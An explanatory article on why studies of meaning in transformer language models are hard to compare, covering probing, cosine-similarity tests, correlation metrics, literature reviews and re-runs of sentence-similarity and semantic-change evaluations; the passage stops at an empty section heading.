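# Why studies of meaning in language models are hard to compare: models, datasets and measurement setups

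## How meaning in a language model is measured

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting a missing word or the next one. Almost all current models use the transformer, a neural network design from 2017. To make its predictions, a transformer computes a long list of numbers for every word in its input, and researchers want to know whether those numbers carry information about meaning. For example, they test whether the numbers for "cup" resemble those for "mug", and whether the numbers for "bank" differ between a river bank and a savings bank. The literature grew fast, and by 2020 *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of Google's BERT alone.

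Results often look inconsistent. *Semantic Structure in Deep Learning*, Pavlick's (2022) review of the field, describes two studies of verb alternations, such as the switch from "spray the wall with paint" to "spray paint onto the wall". Thrush and colleagues found that BERT gives valid alternations significantly higher probability than invalid ones. Kann and colleagues reported chance-level performance for several verb classes, but they used a less standard model and a different task design, and Pavlick concludes that the two results are difficult to compare. To decide whether such studies really disagree, a reader has to know which model, dataset and task design produced each result.

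### From text to vectors

Before a transformer processes text, software splits it into tokens. Many tokens are whole words and others are fragments. GPT-3, for example, receives "linguistics" as "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). Each token enters the model as a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention blends in information from other tokens, and the layer outputs a new vector for each token. This vector is the token's hidden state at that layer, and it is what researchers usually mean by the model's representation of the token. The smaller of the two original BERT models has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so researchers must choose among 12 candidate representations even for a one-token word.

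The sentence "The black cat chased the brown cat" contains the word "cat" twice. A transformer computes a separate vector, called a token-level vector, for each occurrence. Some tests concern the word "cat" in general and need a single type-level vector, which researchers have to construct, for instance by averaging the token-level vectors from many sentences.

Most of the studies use one of two model designs. Encoder models, such as BERT, use the text on both sides of a word and learn by filling in words masked during training. Decoder models, such as the GPT and Llama families, process text from left to right and learn by predicting the next token. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) points out that a decoder's hidden state at a word depends only on that word and the words before it. In the sentence "There's a lot of trash on the bed of the river", an encoder's hidden state at "bed" can reflect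 the word "river", but a decoder's can't because "river" comes later. A test that uses the hidden state at the target word therefore gives the two kinds of model different information.

Language models are trained in stages, so two papers that name the same model may have tested it at different stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict words in huge amounts of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower task, such as question answering. Pavlick cites several analyses in which the top layers of a model contained less linguistic information after fine-tuning than before. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with suitable responses, which turns a text predictor into a system that answers questions.

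### Four families of measurement

The most common way to examine hidden states is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a linguistic property from them while the language model stays frozen. A typical task is semantic role labelling, which for "Mary pushed John" means identifying Mary as the pusher and John as the one pushed. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, built a probe for this and seven other kinds of labelling. For role labelling, the probe receives the vectors for the verb and one of its arguments, and condenses each of these two stretches of text into one vector. A two-layer network then outputs the role. The probe never receives the rest of the sentence, so any information it uses about the context must already be in those vectors.

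To find out how much the words alone contribute, Tenney and colleagues trained the same probe on context-free word vectors. The contextual models beat this baseline clearly on syntax and by comparatively little on semantic tasks. (A probe can also simply memorise its training labels, which is why later researchers added control tasks with random labels.)

A second family of methods needs no training. The researcher computes how similar the vectors for two words or sentences are and compares the result with human similarity ratings for the same pair. The standard word similarity test is *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014), for which 500 people in the United States rated 999 pairs. Its instructions distinguished similarity from relatedness, so "cup" and "mug" should score high, while "car" and "tyre", which are related but different kinds of thing, should not. Probing and vector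 comparison are both intrinsic evaluations, meaning that they test a representation directly against labels or human judgements rather than by its usefulness in an application.

Other studies use the probabilities that the model assigns to words or sentences instead of its hidden states. Pavlick describes a test by Ettinger in which BERT completes "a robin is a ..." and the researcher compares the probability of "bird" with that of "tree". For the typical category names in that test, BERT ranked the right word first every time. But it also produced "bird" after "a robin is not a ...", so the same method can make BERT look good or bad depending on the sentence frame.

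Finally, researchers can ask the model a question in words and score its reply. This has become the obvious method for instruction-tuned models, but it is the least direct. Millière observes that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical tests more than its sensitivity to grammar, because a correct reply also requires a grasp of what "grammatical" means and the ability to put the answer into words.

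*WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) introduced the Word-in-Context task, which is used in three of these families. The task presents two sentences that share a word and asks whether the word has the same sense in both. For example, the "bed" of a river and the bed one sleeps in count as different senses, while "air pollution" and "let in some air" count as the same sense of "air". Guessing yields 50% accuracy, and human annotators without a dictionary reached 80%. Researchers report the result as "WiC accuracy" whether they train a classifier on the word's vectors in the two sentences, set a threshold on the similarity of those vectors, or ask the model the question in a prompt.

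### A worked example

The usual measure of similarity between vectors is the cosine, which compares their directions and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate word vectors with counts of neighbouring words in Wikipedia. Counts of "computer", "data" and "pie" give the vectors (1670, 1683, 5) for "digital", (3325, 3982, 5) for "information" and (2, 8, 442) for "cherry". The cosine of "digital" and "information" is 0.996, although one vector is about twice as long as the other. The cosine of "cherry" and "information" is 0.02.

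To score a model, a researcher computes a cosine for every pair in a dataset and correlates the cosines with the human ratings. Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely the cosines and ratings follow a straight line. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Spearman's correlation, ρ, is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks, so only the order of the pairs matters. Both correlations range from −1 to 1.

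The table below shows five word pairs from SimLex-999 with their actual ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. The vectors are invented and only two numbers long so that the arithmetic is easy to check.

| Pair | Human rating | Vectors | Cosine | Human rank | Cosine rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| student, pupil | 9.40 | (3, 4), (4, 3) | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |
| attention, awareness | 8.73 | (5, 0), (4, −3) | 0.80 | 2 | 3 |
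| win, dominate | 5.68 | (0, 5), (−4, 3) | 0.60 | 3 | 4 |
| smart, dumb | 0.60 | (−3, 4), (−7, 24) | 0.94 | 4 | 2 |
| dirty, narrow | 0.30 | (24, −7), (0, −1) | 0.28 | 5 | 5 |

With a real model, researchers have to make several decisions before they compute a cosine. They choose the model and the text in which to present each word. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) describes two options for decoders. One is to run the word through a number of sentences and average its hidden states, and the other is to insert it into the fixed question "What is the meaning of the word ...?" Researchers also choose a layer, how to combine the vectors when the model receives a word in pieces (averaging is common), and whether to include the special markers that some models add to their input. Together these decisions form the extraction configuration. Using the plain cosine is also a decision, because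 the vectors of real models tend to lie in a narrow cone (anisotropy), and some researchers correct for this first.

When no ranks are tied, Spearman's formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. The five differences here are 0, −1, −1, 2 and 0, and their squares add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70.

Pearson's correlation for the same five rows is 0.49. The pair "smart, dumb" lowers the correlation. Its invented vectors are nearly identical, as those of opposites often are in real models because opposites occur in similar sentences, but the SimLex raters judged the two words very dissimilar. Raters for an older dataset, WordSim-353, were told to treat opposites as similar. If such instructions had moved this one pair to second place in the human ranking, ρ would have been 1.0. Using only five pairs exaggerates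 the effect, but the mechanism is the same with 999.

Studies also differ in which correlation they use. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (2017), the last of a series of annual contests in sentence similarity, scored its entrants by Pearson correlation. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) uses the contest datasets with Spearman correlation, on the grounds that rankings matter more than the actual scores. *Semantic similarity prediction is better than other semantic similarity measures* (2023) reports both, with a linear relationship as the ideal and a consistent order as second best. Each choice is defensible, but a Pearson figure from one paper can't be compared directly with a Spearman figure from another.

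### A score as a function of its protocol

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, has a compact notation for this dependence. He writes the performance of a probe as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), where f is the language model, D_O the data on which it was trained, g the probe, and D_P the annotated dataset on which the probe is trained and tested. For comparisons across all kinds of study it helps to fold the training data into the model and to spell out two items that his notation leaves implicit:

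score = PERF(f, e, D, g, m)

The new symbols are e, the extraction configuration, and m, the metric and the method of averaging over items. D is the dataset, including its version and training-test split, and g is now either a probe or a similarity measure. In the worked example, f and e are invented, D is five pairs from SimLex-999, g is the cosine and m is Spearman's ρ. For a prompted test, the wording of the prompt replaces e, and the rule for turning a reply into "same" or "different" replaces g. The protocol is everything except f.

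Published studies differ in all of these choices, including which vectors they give the probe. Tenney and colleagues' probe scored one to three points higher on average for BERT and GPT when it used a learned weighted mixture of all layers than when it used the top layer joined to the input vectors. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) starts from the same probing design but gives the classifier only the first fragment of each word, whereas the original design condensed whole stretches of text.

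A dataset can change while keeping the same name. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados describe WiC as having 5,428 training, 638 development and 1,400 test items. *Word Usage Similarity Estimation with Sentence Representations and Automatic Substitutes* (2019) used version 0.1, whose official split has 7,618 training, 702 development and 1,366 test items.

### Levels, rankings and layers

When two papers seem to disagree, it helps to check what kind of claim each one makes. Some claims are about how high a model scores, for example that it gets 65% on WiC or performs "at human level". Others are about how models rank against each other, or how deep in the network a property is found.

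Absolute scores are the least stable results, because they can change with the model, the dataset or the measurement setup. In the original WiC experiments, the smaller BERT model scored 60.2% with a trained classifier and 65.4% with a cosine threshold. Changing the prompt can make a larger difference. *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) tested six instruction-tuned models on a version of the task with coarse sense distinctions. Their mean accuracy was 74.9% with the question alone and 84.9% when the prompt also listed the candidate senses and asked for an explanation before the answer.

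Interpreting the level of a score also requires a baseline and an upper bound. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8, which can't be called high or low without them. The upper bound can depend on how human agreement is calculated. For WordSim-353, Hill and colleagues report that two raters agree with each other at ρ = 0.61 on average, but a single rater agrees with the average of all the others at 0.756. One model of the time scored 0.713, which is above the first figure but below the second.

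Rankings of models can be easier to compare than their scores. If both models go through the same protocol, a harder test set or a stricter metric may lower both scores without changing their order. Belinkov mentions a few studies in which more complex probes raised the scores while the relative trends stayed similar, though he adds that other measures can reverse the order. The WiC results are a weak example of such a reversal. With the trained classifier, the smaller BERT model beat the larger by 60.2% to 57.4%. With the threshold, the larger led by 65.5% to 65.4%, which is about one item in a test set of 1,400, so the smaller model's lead disappeared more than the order reversed.

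The prompted results are harder to explain away because the two conditions were similar except for a list of senses. Zhou and colleagues asked for an explanation in both. Without the list, the small Mistral model beat the small Llama 3 model by 73.0% to 67.0%; with the list, Llama 3 won by 83.5% to 61.5%. A shared protocol makes a ranking fair, but a second protocol is needed to find out whether the ranking holds beyond the first.

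Two studies can report very different accuracies and still agree on the layer where a property scores highest, because a dataset that lowers the score equally at every layer does not move the peak. The studies do need to match in whatever can affect layers unequally, namely the token the vector comes from, the measure applied at each layer, and the method of locating the property. One researcher may test every layer separately and report the best, whereas *A Matter of Framing* trains its probe on a mixture of layers and analyses the learned weights. Depth also needs a common scale, since layer 8 is two thirds of the way up a 12-layer model but a quarter of the way up a 32-layer one.

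The layer where meaning is easiest to detect also depends on the architecture. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites a study of Llama-2, a decoder with 32 layers, in which word meaning was easiest to detect around layers 6 to 8, and contrasts this with encoders, where later layers are typically more informative. Some properties also have no single peak. Using linear probes on large models, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the identity of the input token is easiest to recover in the earliest layers, harder in the middle, somewhat easier again later, and harder again near the end. Two studies that each report one layer for such a property could therefore disagree even if both measured correctly.

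## What reviews of the literature show about overlap between studies

To compare two models from published scores, a reader needs studies that share most of a protocol, and at the very least a task. Several research groups have reviewed the literature, tallied which models were tested on which tasks, and found that even a shared task is uncommon.

### Probing studies rarely test the same things

The most detailed count is in *Holmes A Benchmark to Assess the Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed the field before introducing a benchmark. The survey began with about 28,000 papers from 2015 to August 2023, most of them from the main conferences on language processing. A program selected 493 papers with "probing" or "probe" in the title, at least ten times in the text, or in the abstract and at least five times in the text. The researchers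 then checked these by hand, removed papers about unrelated matters such as "probing hash tables", and added some older work that used different terms, ending up with 274 studies.

These search words probably miss many papers that correlate cosine similarities with human ratings, because researchers who use that method have little reason to write "probing". Of the studies the survey includes, 74% trained a classifier on hidden states and 20% had the model fill in masked words.

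Together the 274 studies covered 289 tasks and 161 models. Researchers tested BERT on 72% of the tasks and RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, on 42%. They tested only one other model on more than 20% of the tasks. The most common task was part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on. Researchers used it on 23% of the models, and they used no other task on more than 20%.

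A full grid of 289 tasks and 161 models has 46,529 cells. If no task except part-of-speech tagging was used to test more than a fifth of the models, at least about four fifths of the cells are empty, and the real figure is probably much higher. Even the two most studied models may share few tasks. BERT was tested on 72% of the tasks and RoBERTa on 42%, so the share of tasks used to test both could be anywhere from 14% to 42%.

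The invented scores below show why the gaps matter. Each row comes from a different study.

| Model | Part-of-speech tagging | Semantic roles | Word senses | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 86 | – | – |
| B | – | 88 | 70 | – |
| C | – | – | – | 64 |

Model A has the highest average, 91 against 79 for B and 64 for C, but only because its study used easier tasks. On the one task that A and B share, B leads by two points. If B had the same lead on every task, it would be the better model overall, but nobody has checked whether it does. If B were to score 90 on part-of-speech tagging and A were to score 75 on word senses, A would be ahead on both tasks. Model C shares no task with the others, so with a score of 64 it could still rank first, second or third.

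The two-point lead itself is also doubtful, because the two studies may have used different layers or probes. The choice of layers alone can change a score by that much, as it did for Tenney and colleagues.

BERT dominates these studies and has scores on most tasks, so readers can compare which properties are easier to recover from it. Comparing different models is harder because it requires a task on which many of them have been tested. Part-of-speech tagging comes closest, but it tests grammar rather than meaning.

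For each paper in their survey, Waldis and colleagues also divided the number of citations from other surveyed papers by the number from everywhere else, adding one to both counts to avoid zeros. The average ratio was 0.1. They take this as a sign of scattered research, and it does suggest that few probing studies build on one another. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because a paper cited widely outside the field also gets a low ratio.

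Studies of probing methods themselves, such as those that introduced control tasks, make up 12.5% of the survey and together cover only 24 models and 36 tasks. For most tasks with published probing results, therefore, no one has examined the method on that task.

### A larger review of syntax

In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed studies of what transformers represent about syntax, the structure of sentences. They searched Google Scholar and followed the references in six earlier reviews, finding 636 articles up to the end of July 2025. They excluded studies of other architectures and papers without experiments on syntax, which left 337 articles with 3,074 datapoints.

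BERT accounts for 30% of the results in this database, or 58% with its variants included. The 30% is not comparable with the 72% in the earlier survey, which is the share of tasks on which someone had tested BERT. A model can be tested on most tasks and still account for a much smaller share of results if many other models are each tested on a few. The literature is also narrow in other ways, as 69% of the articles test only English and only 13% compare encoders with decoders.

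Partial reporting reduces the overlap further. The most common benchmark in the database is BLiMP, which consists of pairs of English sentences that differ in one detail, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model passes an item if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. BLiMP covers 12 kinds of phenomena, and the average over all of them can hide large differences. Graichen and colleagues found 25 papers with BLiMP scores, of which 11 gave results by category and 14 gave only the average. The researchers behind those 14 papers must have had the category results, but readers can't find out how the models handled, for example, quantifiers such as "fewer than six".

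Outside the benchmarks, the reviewers collected more than 1,500 accuracy scores from 76 studies in 113 languages. Since these came from different materials, a plain average would mean little, so they fitted a regression. In simplified form it is

accuracy = b₀ + b(phenomenon) + b(model type) + b(language support) + u(model) + v(study) + error

The b terms are effects that apply across all studies. Language support is a rating of how many digital resources a language has. The u and v terms are random effects, meaning that each model and each study gets its own upward or downward shift, which the regression treats as a draw from a normal distribution. A study with unusually easy sentences gets a high v, so its scores don't make the phenomenon it tested look easier than it is.

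Each step up in language support was associated with a gain of about 6.5 percentage points. Part-of-speech and other word-level properties were 12 points above average and agreement was 11 points above, while negation and argument structure (who does what to whom, including verb alternations such as the one with "spray") were each 9 points below. These results only partly fit the common view that grammar is easier for models than meaning. Hierarchical sentence structure, which is pure syntax, was also below average, and pronoun reference, which depends on meaning, was not clearly different from the average.

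The regression also needs overlap, because a study that tests only one phenomenon can't be used on its own to tell whether the phenomenon is hard or the set of sentences is. The regression's estimate then depends on other studies and on its assumption about how the shifts are distributed. In the review, 62% of the articles covered a single category of syntax. One study, by Jumelet and colleagues, supplied 77% of the datapoints on agreement, so the figure for agreement depends heavily on that study's materials.

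The comparison between encoders and decoders shows how much the choice of data matters. In a separate regression on 134 average BLiMP scores, decoders scored about nine points lower than encoders for the same amount of training data. In the larger regression, which mixed materials and languages, decoders scored 1.8 points higher with a standard error of 3 points, so there was no detectable difference. It is hard to say which result should carry more weight, because using only BLiMP holds the test constant but limits the comparison to English, while the larger dataset is broader but much noisier.

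The field's research habits probably carry over from syntax to semantics, since many papers test both together on the same few models. The findings about difficulty and ranking are less likely to carry over. Whether a verb agrees with its subject usually has a clear answer, but how similar "cup" is to "mug" is a matter of degree, and researchers disagree about which phenomena count as semantic.

The reviewers ranked the models on each BLiMP phenomenon and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two orderings on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.58, so models that did well on one phenomenon tended to do well on others. Quantifiers, arguably the category closest to meaning, were the clear exception, with only weak to moderate correlations. This evidence comes from one category in one benchmark, but it is a reason not to assume that the best model at syntax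 is also the best at semantics.

### Reviews of meaning

López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models*, cover semantics directly. They filtered about 5,580 search results down to 160 papers, 82 of which deal with the meaning of words or sentences. They included only studies that look inside pretrained models, and left out studies of fine-tuned models, chat models or outputs alone. BERT and its single-language variants appear in 122 of the 160 papers. None of the papers studied Llama.

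López-Otal and colleagues are generally positive about how well language models capture meaning. BERT's vectors, for example, reflect whether a word has several senses and distinguish the literal from the figurative use of idioms. The reviewers report no consensus on where in the network meaning is found. Some studies point to the middle layers, some to the middle and upper layers, and one to the lower layers, while others find semantic information spread over the whole network. The main point of agreement is that the lower layers mostly carry information about individual words.

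Part of this disagreement may come from the word "semantics". The review lists a study by Chronis and Erk in which layer 7 of BERT best represented similarity between words and layer 12 best represented relatedness. This result comes from one team and one model, but it suggests that two papers that each tested one of these properties could report very different layers for "word meaning" and both be right. The boundary between "middle" and "upper" layers also varies from study to study, as Graichen and colleagues noticed. López-Otal and colleagues, for example, call layers 4 to 7 of a 12-layer model "middle" and layers 8 to 12 "upper".

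Negation is a similar case. The review contrasts work by Choenni and Shutova, in which models encode negation well, with two studies that had less favourable results. Zhao and Bethard looked for information about which part of a sentence a negation applies to, and found it in the smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa but not clearly in the larger ones. Celikkanat and colleagues compared sentences such as "The boy played the piano" with their negations and found that the vectors of the individual words changed more than expected. A model could easily show both patterns, so the studies are not really giving competing answers to the same question.

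Reviews can also disagree with each other. In *Semantics of Multiword Expressions in Transformer-Based Models*, Miletić and Schulte im Walde (2024) surveyed research on multiword expressions, such as idioms and many compounds, whose meaning belongs to several words together. They conclude that this meaning is found mostly in early layers. But López-Otal and colleagues list a study of compounds by Buijtelaar and Pezzelle that found it in layers 8 and 9 of the 12-layer BERT and layers 19 and 20 of the 24-layer version, about two thirds to four fifths of the way up. Compounds are only one type of multiword expression, so the conflict may be smaller than it looks. Miletić and Schulte im Walde describe their field as "often disjoint strands of research" and ask for evaluation setups that are easier to compare.

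*Probing for Compositionality in LLMs* (Marro, 2025), a more recent review, tries to rank semantic properties by how well models represent them. It covers 21 probing studies relevant to compositional meaning, the way the meaning of a sentence is built from the meanings of its parts. Marro sorted their results by F1, a score that combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Scores above 90 count as good, 70 to 90 as moderate, 60 to 70 as fair and below 60 as poor. Results were good for semantic roles, moderate for relations between words, fair for logical operators and poor for monotonicity, which governs whether "no dogs bark" implies "no small dogs bark". Marro concludes that models represent words and local relations well, but that the evidence on whether they represent the meaning of whole propositions is inconclusive.

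The trend is plausible, but the bands are too crude to establish it. They pool scores from different models, datasets and probes, and an F1 of 65 means something different with two possible labels than with twenty. Some cells, including the one for monotonicity, rest on a single study. The properties of predicates fall in the "good" band in the study by Tenney and colleagues but in the "fair" band in one by Chen and Gao, who used a different probing design. If a change of design can move the same property by two bands, design differences could also explain a two-band difference between properties.

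Most of these reviews also cover only one kind of evidence, so they can't show whether a model uses the properties it represents. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), a survey of whether models can recombine familiar parts in new ways, recommends supporting claims about behaviour with evidence from the models' representations. It focuses on tests in English.

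### Why reviews can't isolate causes

Suppose a reviewer recorded every feature of every study and let a regression work out which ones matter. Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs (2025), in *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models*, did roughly this for a neighbouring problem, the classification of Twitter posts as positive or negative. Many of their systems are simpler than transformers, and none of the studies is about probing, but the statistics are the same. They had 195 accuracy scores from 20 studies, and split each one (after a transformation) into four parts:

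score = overall mean + study effect + effect of the trial within its study + sampling error

The average accuracy was 80%. About 71% of the variance was between studies and 29% was between trials in the same study, while sampling error accounted for almost none. So a score depended more on which paper it came from than on which of the paper's systems produced it.

Rohde and colleagues then added twelve features, including the type of classifier, the number of sentiment classes and the size of the training set. They measured the explained share as R² = 1 − (variance with the features) / (variance without them). Together, the features explained 33% of the variance between studies, so two thirds of it came from something the reviewers hadn't recorded or couldn't record. The regression can't identify what caused the explained third either, because many features occur together in a sample of only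 20 studies. For example, higher accuracy with one classifier could be due to the classifier itself or to easier data in the papers that used it.

The literature on transformers has the same problem on a larger scale. Graichen and colleagues note that studies that test only decoders almost never use probing, because most of them are recent and probing has become less popular. When older papers on BERT and newer papers on GPT-style models reach different conclusions, they usually differ in method as well as model.

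Mechanistic studies, which trace how individual parts of a network contribute to its behaviour, were even harder to combine. The review includes 140 of them, with more than 80 different methods. Groups divided by method and phenomenon were too small and too varied to pool, so the reviewers instead counted what the original researchers had concluded. In 79% of the studies, those researchers reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge.

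For probing, the figure was even higher, with 85% of 147 studies reporting that they had recovered syntactic information. Publication bias, the tendency for positive findings to be published more often than negative ones, could inflate such counts. For example, if only half of all probing experiments succeeded, and researchers published every success but only 18% of the failures, the published success rate would still be 85%. Nobody knows the real proportions, and a bias that strong would be surprising, but the 85% figure alone can't rule it out.

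Probing success rates hardly differed between syntactic phenomena, although the accuracy of the models' outputs did. Graichen and colleagues take this as a sign that a successful probe is a poor measure of how well a model represents or uses syntax. Selective publication could also make the success rates look similar, because more failures would go unpublished for the phenomena where probes fail most often.

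A review's selection rules can add to the bias. López-Otal and colleagues excluded articles with fewer than three citations and, to keep the number manageable, took only those that Google Scholar ranked highest for each year. Graichen and colleagues accepted preprints, which lets in some work that journals and conferences rejected. Neither approach can include failed experiments that nobody wrote up.

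## What happens when published results are re-run under one protocol

Reviewers can only work with the scores that other researchers chose to publish. In a re-run, one team obtains the models, scores them all with the same data and rules, and compares the results with the published ones. If a model's score changes when the team changes only the scoring rule, the rule must be the cause. Researchers have re-run published results for two meaning-related tasks, rating how similar two sentences are and finding words whose meaning has changed over time.

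### Ten papers, six ways of scoring

SimCSE is a way of fine-tuning BERT or RoBERTa so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) compared the method with earlier ones on seven English datasets of sentence pairs with human ratings. Five of them, STS12 to STS16, come from the annual semantic textual similarity (STS) contests of 2012 to 2016. The other two are the STS Benchmark and SICK-R. Gao and colleagues also listed the scoring procedures in nine earlier papers alongside their own. The ten papers used six different combinations of three scoring choices.

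In two of the ten papers, researchers trained a linear regression on the sentence vectors for the STS Benchmark and SICK-R. This is the default in SentEval, a popular evaluation toolkit, and it makes the test a kind of probe. The others used plain cosine similarity. Six papers report Spearman correlations, three report Pearson and one reports both.

The choice of correlation alone can change a ranking. *Sentence Meta-Embeddings for Unsupervised Semantic Textual Similarity* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) reports both Pearson's and Spearman's correlations on the STS Benchmark, multiplied by 100 as is usual for this task. The models tested include Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT fine-tuned for comparing sentences, and ParaNMT, a much simpler model that averages the vectors of small pieces of text. ParaNMT scored higher than Sentence-BERT on Pearson's correlation (79.8 to 76.2) but lower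 on Spearman's (78.9 to 79.2).

### Why pooling changes a rank correlation

The third choice is how to combine subsets. Each dataset from STS12 to STS16 has several, taken from different sources. STS15, for example, includes news headlines, image captions and students' answers. Gao and colleagues found three rules for turning the subsets into one score per year:

- "all": put the pairs from every subset into one list and compute a single correlation.
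- "mean": compute a correlation for each subset and take the plain average, (ρ₁ + … + ρₖ) / k.
- "wmean": weight that average by the number of pairs in each subset, (n₁ρ₁ + … + nₖρₖ) / (n₁ + … + nₖ).

Four of the ten papers used "all", four used "mean" and two used "wmean". Most don't state which one they used, so Gao and colleagues inferred some of the settings from code and from matching numbers.

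The invented example below has four pairs of captions and three pairs of headlines. The ranks are for the pooled list of seven.

| Subset | Human rating | Cosine | Human rank | Cosine rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| captions | 4.5 | 0.95 | 2 | 1 |
| captions | 3.5 | 0.90 | 3 | 2 |
| captions | 2.5 | 0.85 | 5 | 3 |
| captions | 1.5 | 0.80 | 6 | 4 |
| headlines | 5.0 | 0.60 | 1 | 6 |
| headlines | 3.0 | 0.70 | 4 | 5 |
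| headlines | 1.0 | 0.50 | 7 | 7 |

Among the captions, the cosines and ratings have the same order, so ρ = 1. Among the headlines, the top two pairs are swapped, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The "mean" score is therefore 0.75, and the "wmean" score is (4 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) / 7 = 0.79. For "all", the squared rank differences in the table add to 36, so ρ = 1 − 216/336 = 0.36.

The pooled score is so low because this model gives every pair of captions a higher cosine than every pair of headlines, regardless of the human ratings. A correlation within one subset isn't affected by this, because it never compares a caption pair with a headline pair. In the pooled list, 12 of the 21 possible comparisons are of that kind.

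Pooling can also raise a score. Suppose people rate all three pairs in one subset above all three in another. The model's cosines also rank the first subset higher, but they reverse the order within each subset. The correlation within each subset is then −1, but the pooled correlation is 0.54. A model can get a fairly good pooled score just by distinguishing kinds of text that have different average ratings.

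### A ranking that depends on the averaging rule

Gao and colleagues recomputed results for Sentence-BERT and for BERT-whitening, a correction for anisotropy. Whitening shifts and rescales BERT's sentence vectors so that they average zero and their entries are uncorrelated with equal variance. One version computes the shift and scale from sentences in natural language inference (NLI) datasets, in which people have labelled whether one sentence follows from another. The "target" version uses the sentences of the test datasets themselves, without their ratings.

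The scores are Spearman correlations averaged over the seven datasets.

| Method | "all" | "wmean" |
|---|---|---|
| SimCSE, without labelled data | 76.25 | 76.46 |
| Sentence-BERT | 74.85 | 73.55 |
| BERT-whitening, NLI | 66.28 | 67.59 |
| BERT-whitening, target | 64.26 | 69.19 |

The two columns use the same models, sentences and ratings. Whitening works better with NLI sentences under "all", by 2.0 points, but better with the target sentences under "wmean", by 1.6 points. Sentence-BERT beats whitening with the target sentences under both rules, by 10.6 points under one and 4.4 under the other.

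Most of the change comes from STS12, where the target version scores 42.88 under "all" and 63.38 under "wmean", so its cosine levels must be inconsistent across subsets, as in the invented example. On STS13, pooling instead raises its score from 73.01 to 77.77. The ranking reverses only when STS12 is included. On the average of the other six datasets, the target version leads under both rules, by 0.1 points under "all" and 1.5 under "wmean".

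The published figures mixed the two rules. The average in the Sentence-BERT paper, 74.89, almost exactly matches the recomputed "all" score, while the published 69.21 for target whitening matches "wmean". Subtracting one from the other gives Sentence-BERT a lead of 5.7 points, which is wrong under either rule. Reading the papers closely would not have helped much, because Li and colleagues, who developed the related correction BERT-flow, wrote that they had followed the Sentence-BERT setting, but Gao and colleagues concluded that Li's group had used "wmean".

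SimCSE's first place is more secure, as its score hardly changes. Gao and colleagues preferred "all" for a comparison that included their own method, but SimCSE would have beaten these methods under "wmean" too.

Two researchers who agree on all three choices may still use different data. Poerner and colleagues found that SentEval was missing one of the four STS13 subsets, which consists of machine translations, and added it by hand. Sentence-BERT did worst on that subset. Its plain average Pearson correlation on STS13 is 63.2 with the subset and would have been 69.4 without it.

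### Measuring change in word meaning

In the 19th century, an English writer who mentioned "planes" probably meant flat surfaces, but today the word usually refers to aircraft. Lexical semantic change detection is the task of automatically finding words whose meanings have changed. In the most common form of the task, researchers give a system two collections of text from different periods and a list of target words. The system ranks the words by how much their meanings have changed, and the researchers compute Spearman's correlation between this ranking and one based on human judgements.

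When Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 1*, set up the first shared contest for the task, they noted that almost all earlier papers differed in how they evaluated systems. The contest covered English, German, Swedish and Latin. For most of the data, annotators read two sentences containing the same word and rated how closely its uses were related, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical). An algorithm then grouped the uses into clusters, which stand for senses. If p and q are the shares of each sense in the early and the late period, and m is the average of the two, the degree of change is the Jensen–Shannon distance:

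change = √( ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ) )

This measure is 0 if each sense keeps the same share of the word's uses and 1 if the two periods have no sense in common. A word that starts with one sense and later splits its uses evenly between that sense and a new one gets 0.56.

Most systems based on language models compare vectors directly, without clustering them. Average pairwise distance (APD) pairs every early use with every late use and averages the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine. Prototype distance (PRT) averages the early vectors into one vector and the late vectors into another, then takes the cosine distance between the two.

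The two measures can disagree. Suppose a word has two senses with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its uses are split evenly between them in both periods. Nothing has changed, and PRT is 0, but APD is 0.5 because half of the pairs combine different senses. If the second sense then dies out, so all the late uses are (1, 0), PRT rises to 0.29 while APD stays at 0.5. In this example PRT looks like the better measure, because a word with several senses can have a high APD without having changed.

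### Four models in eight languages

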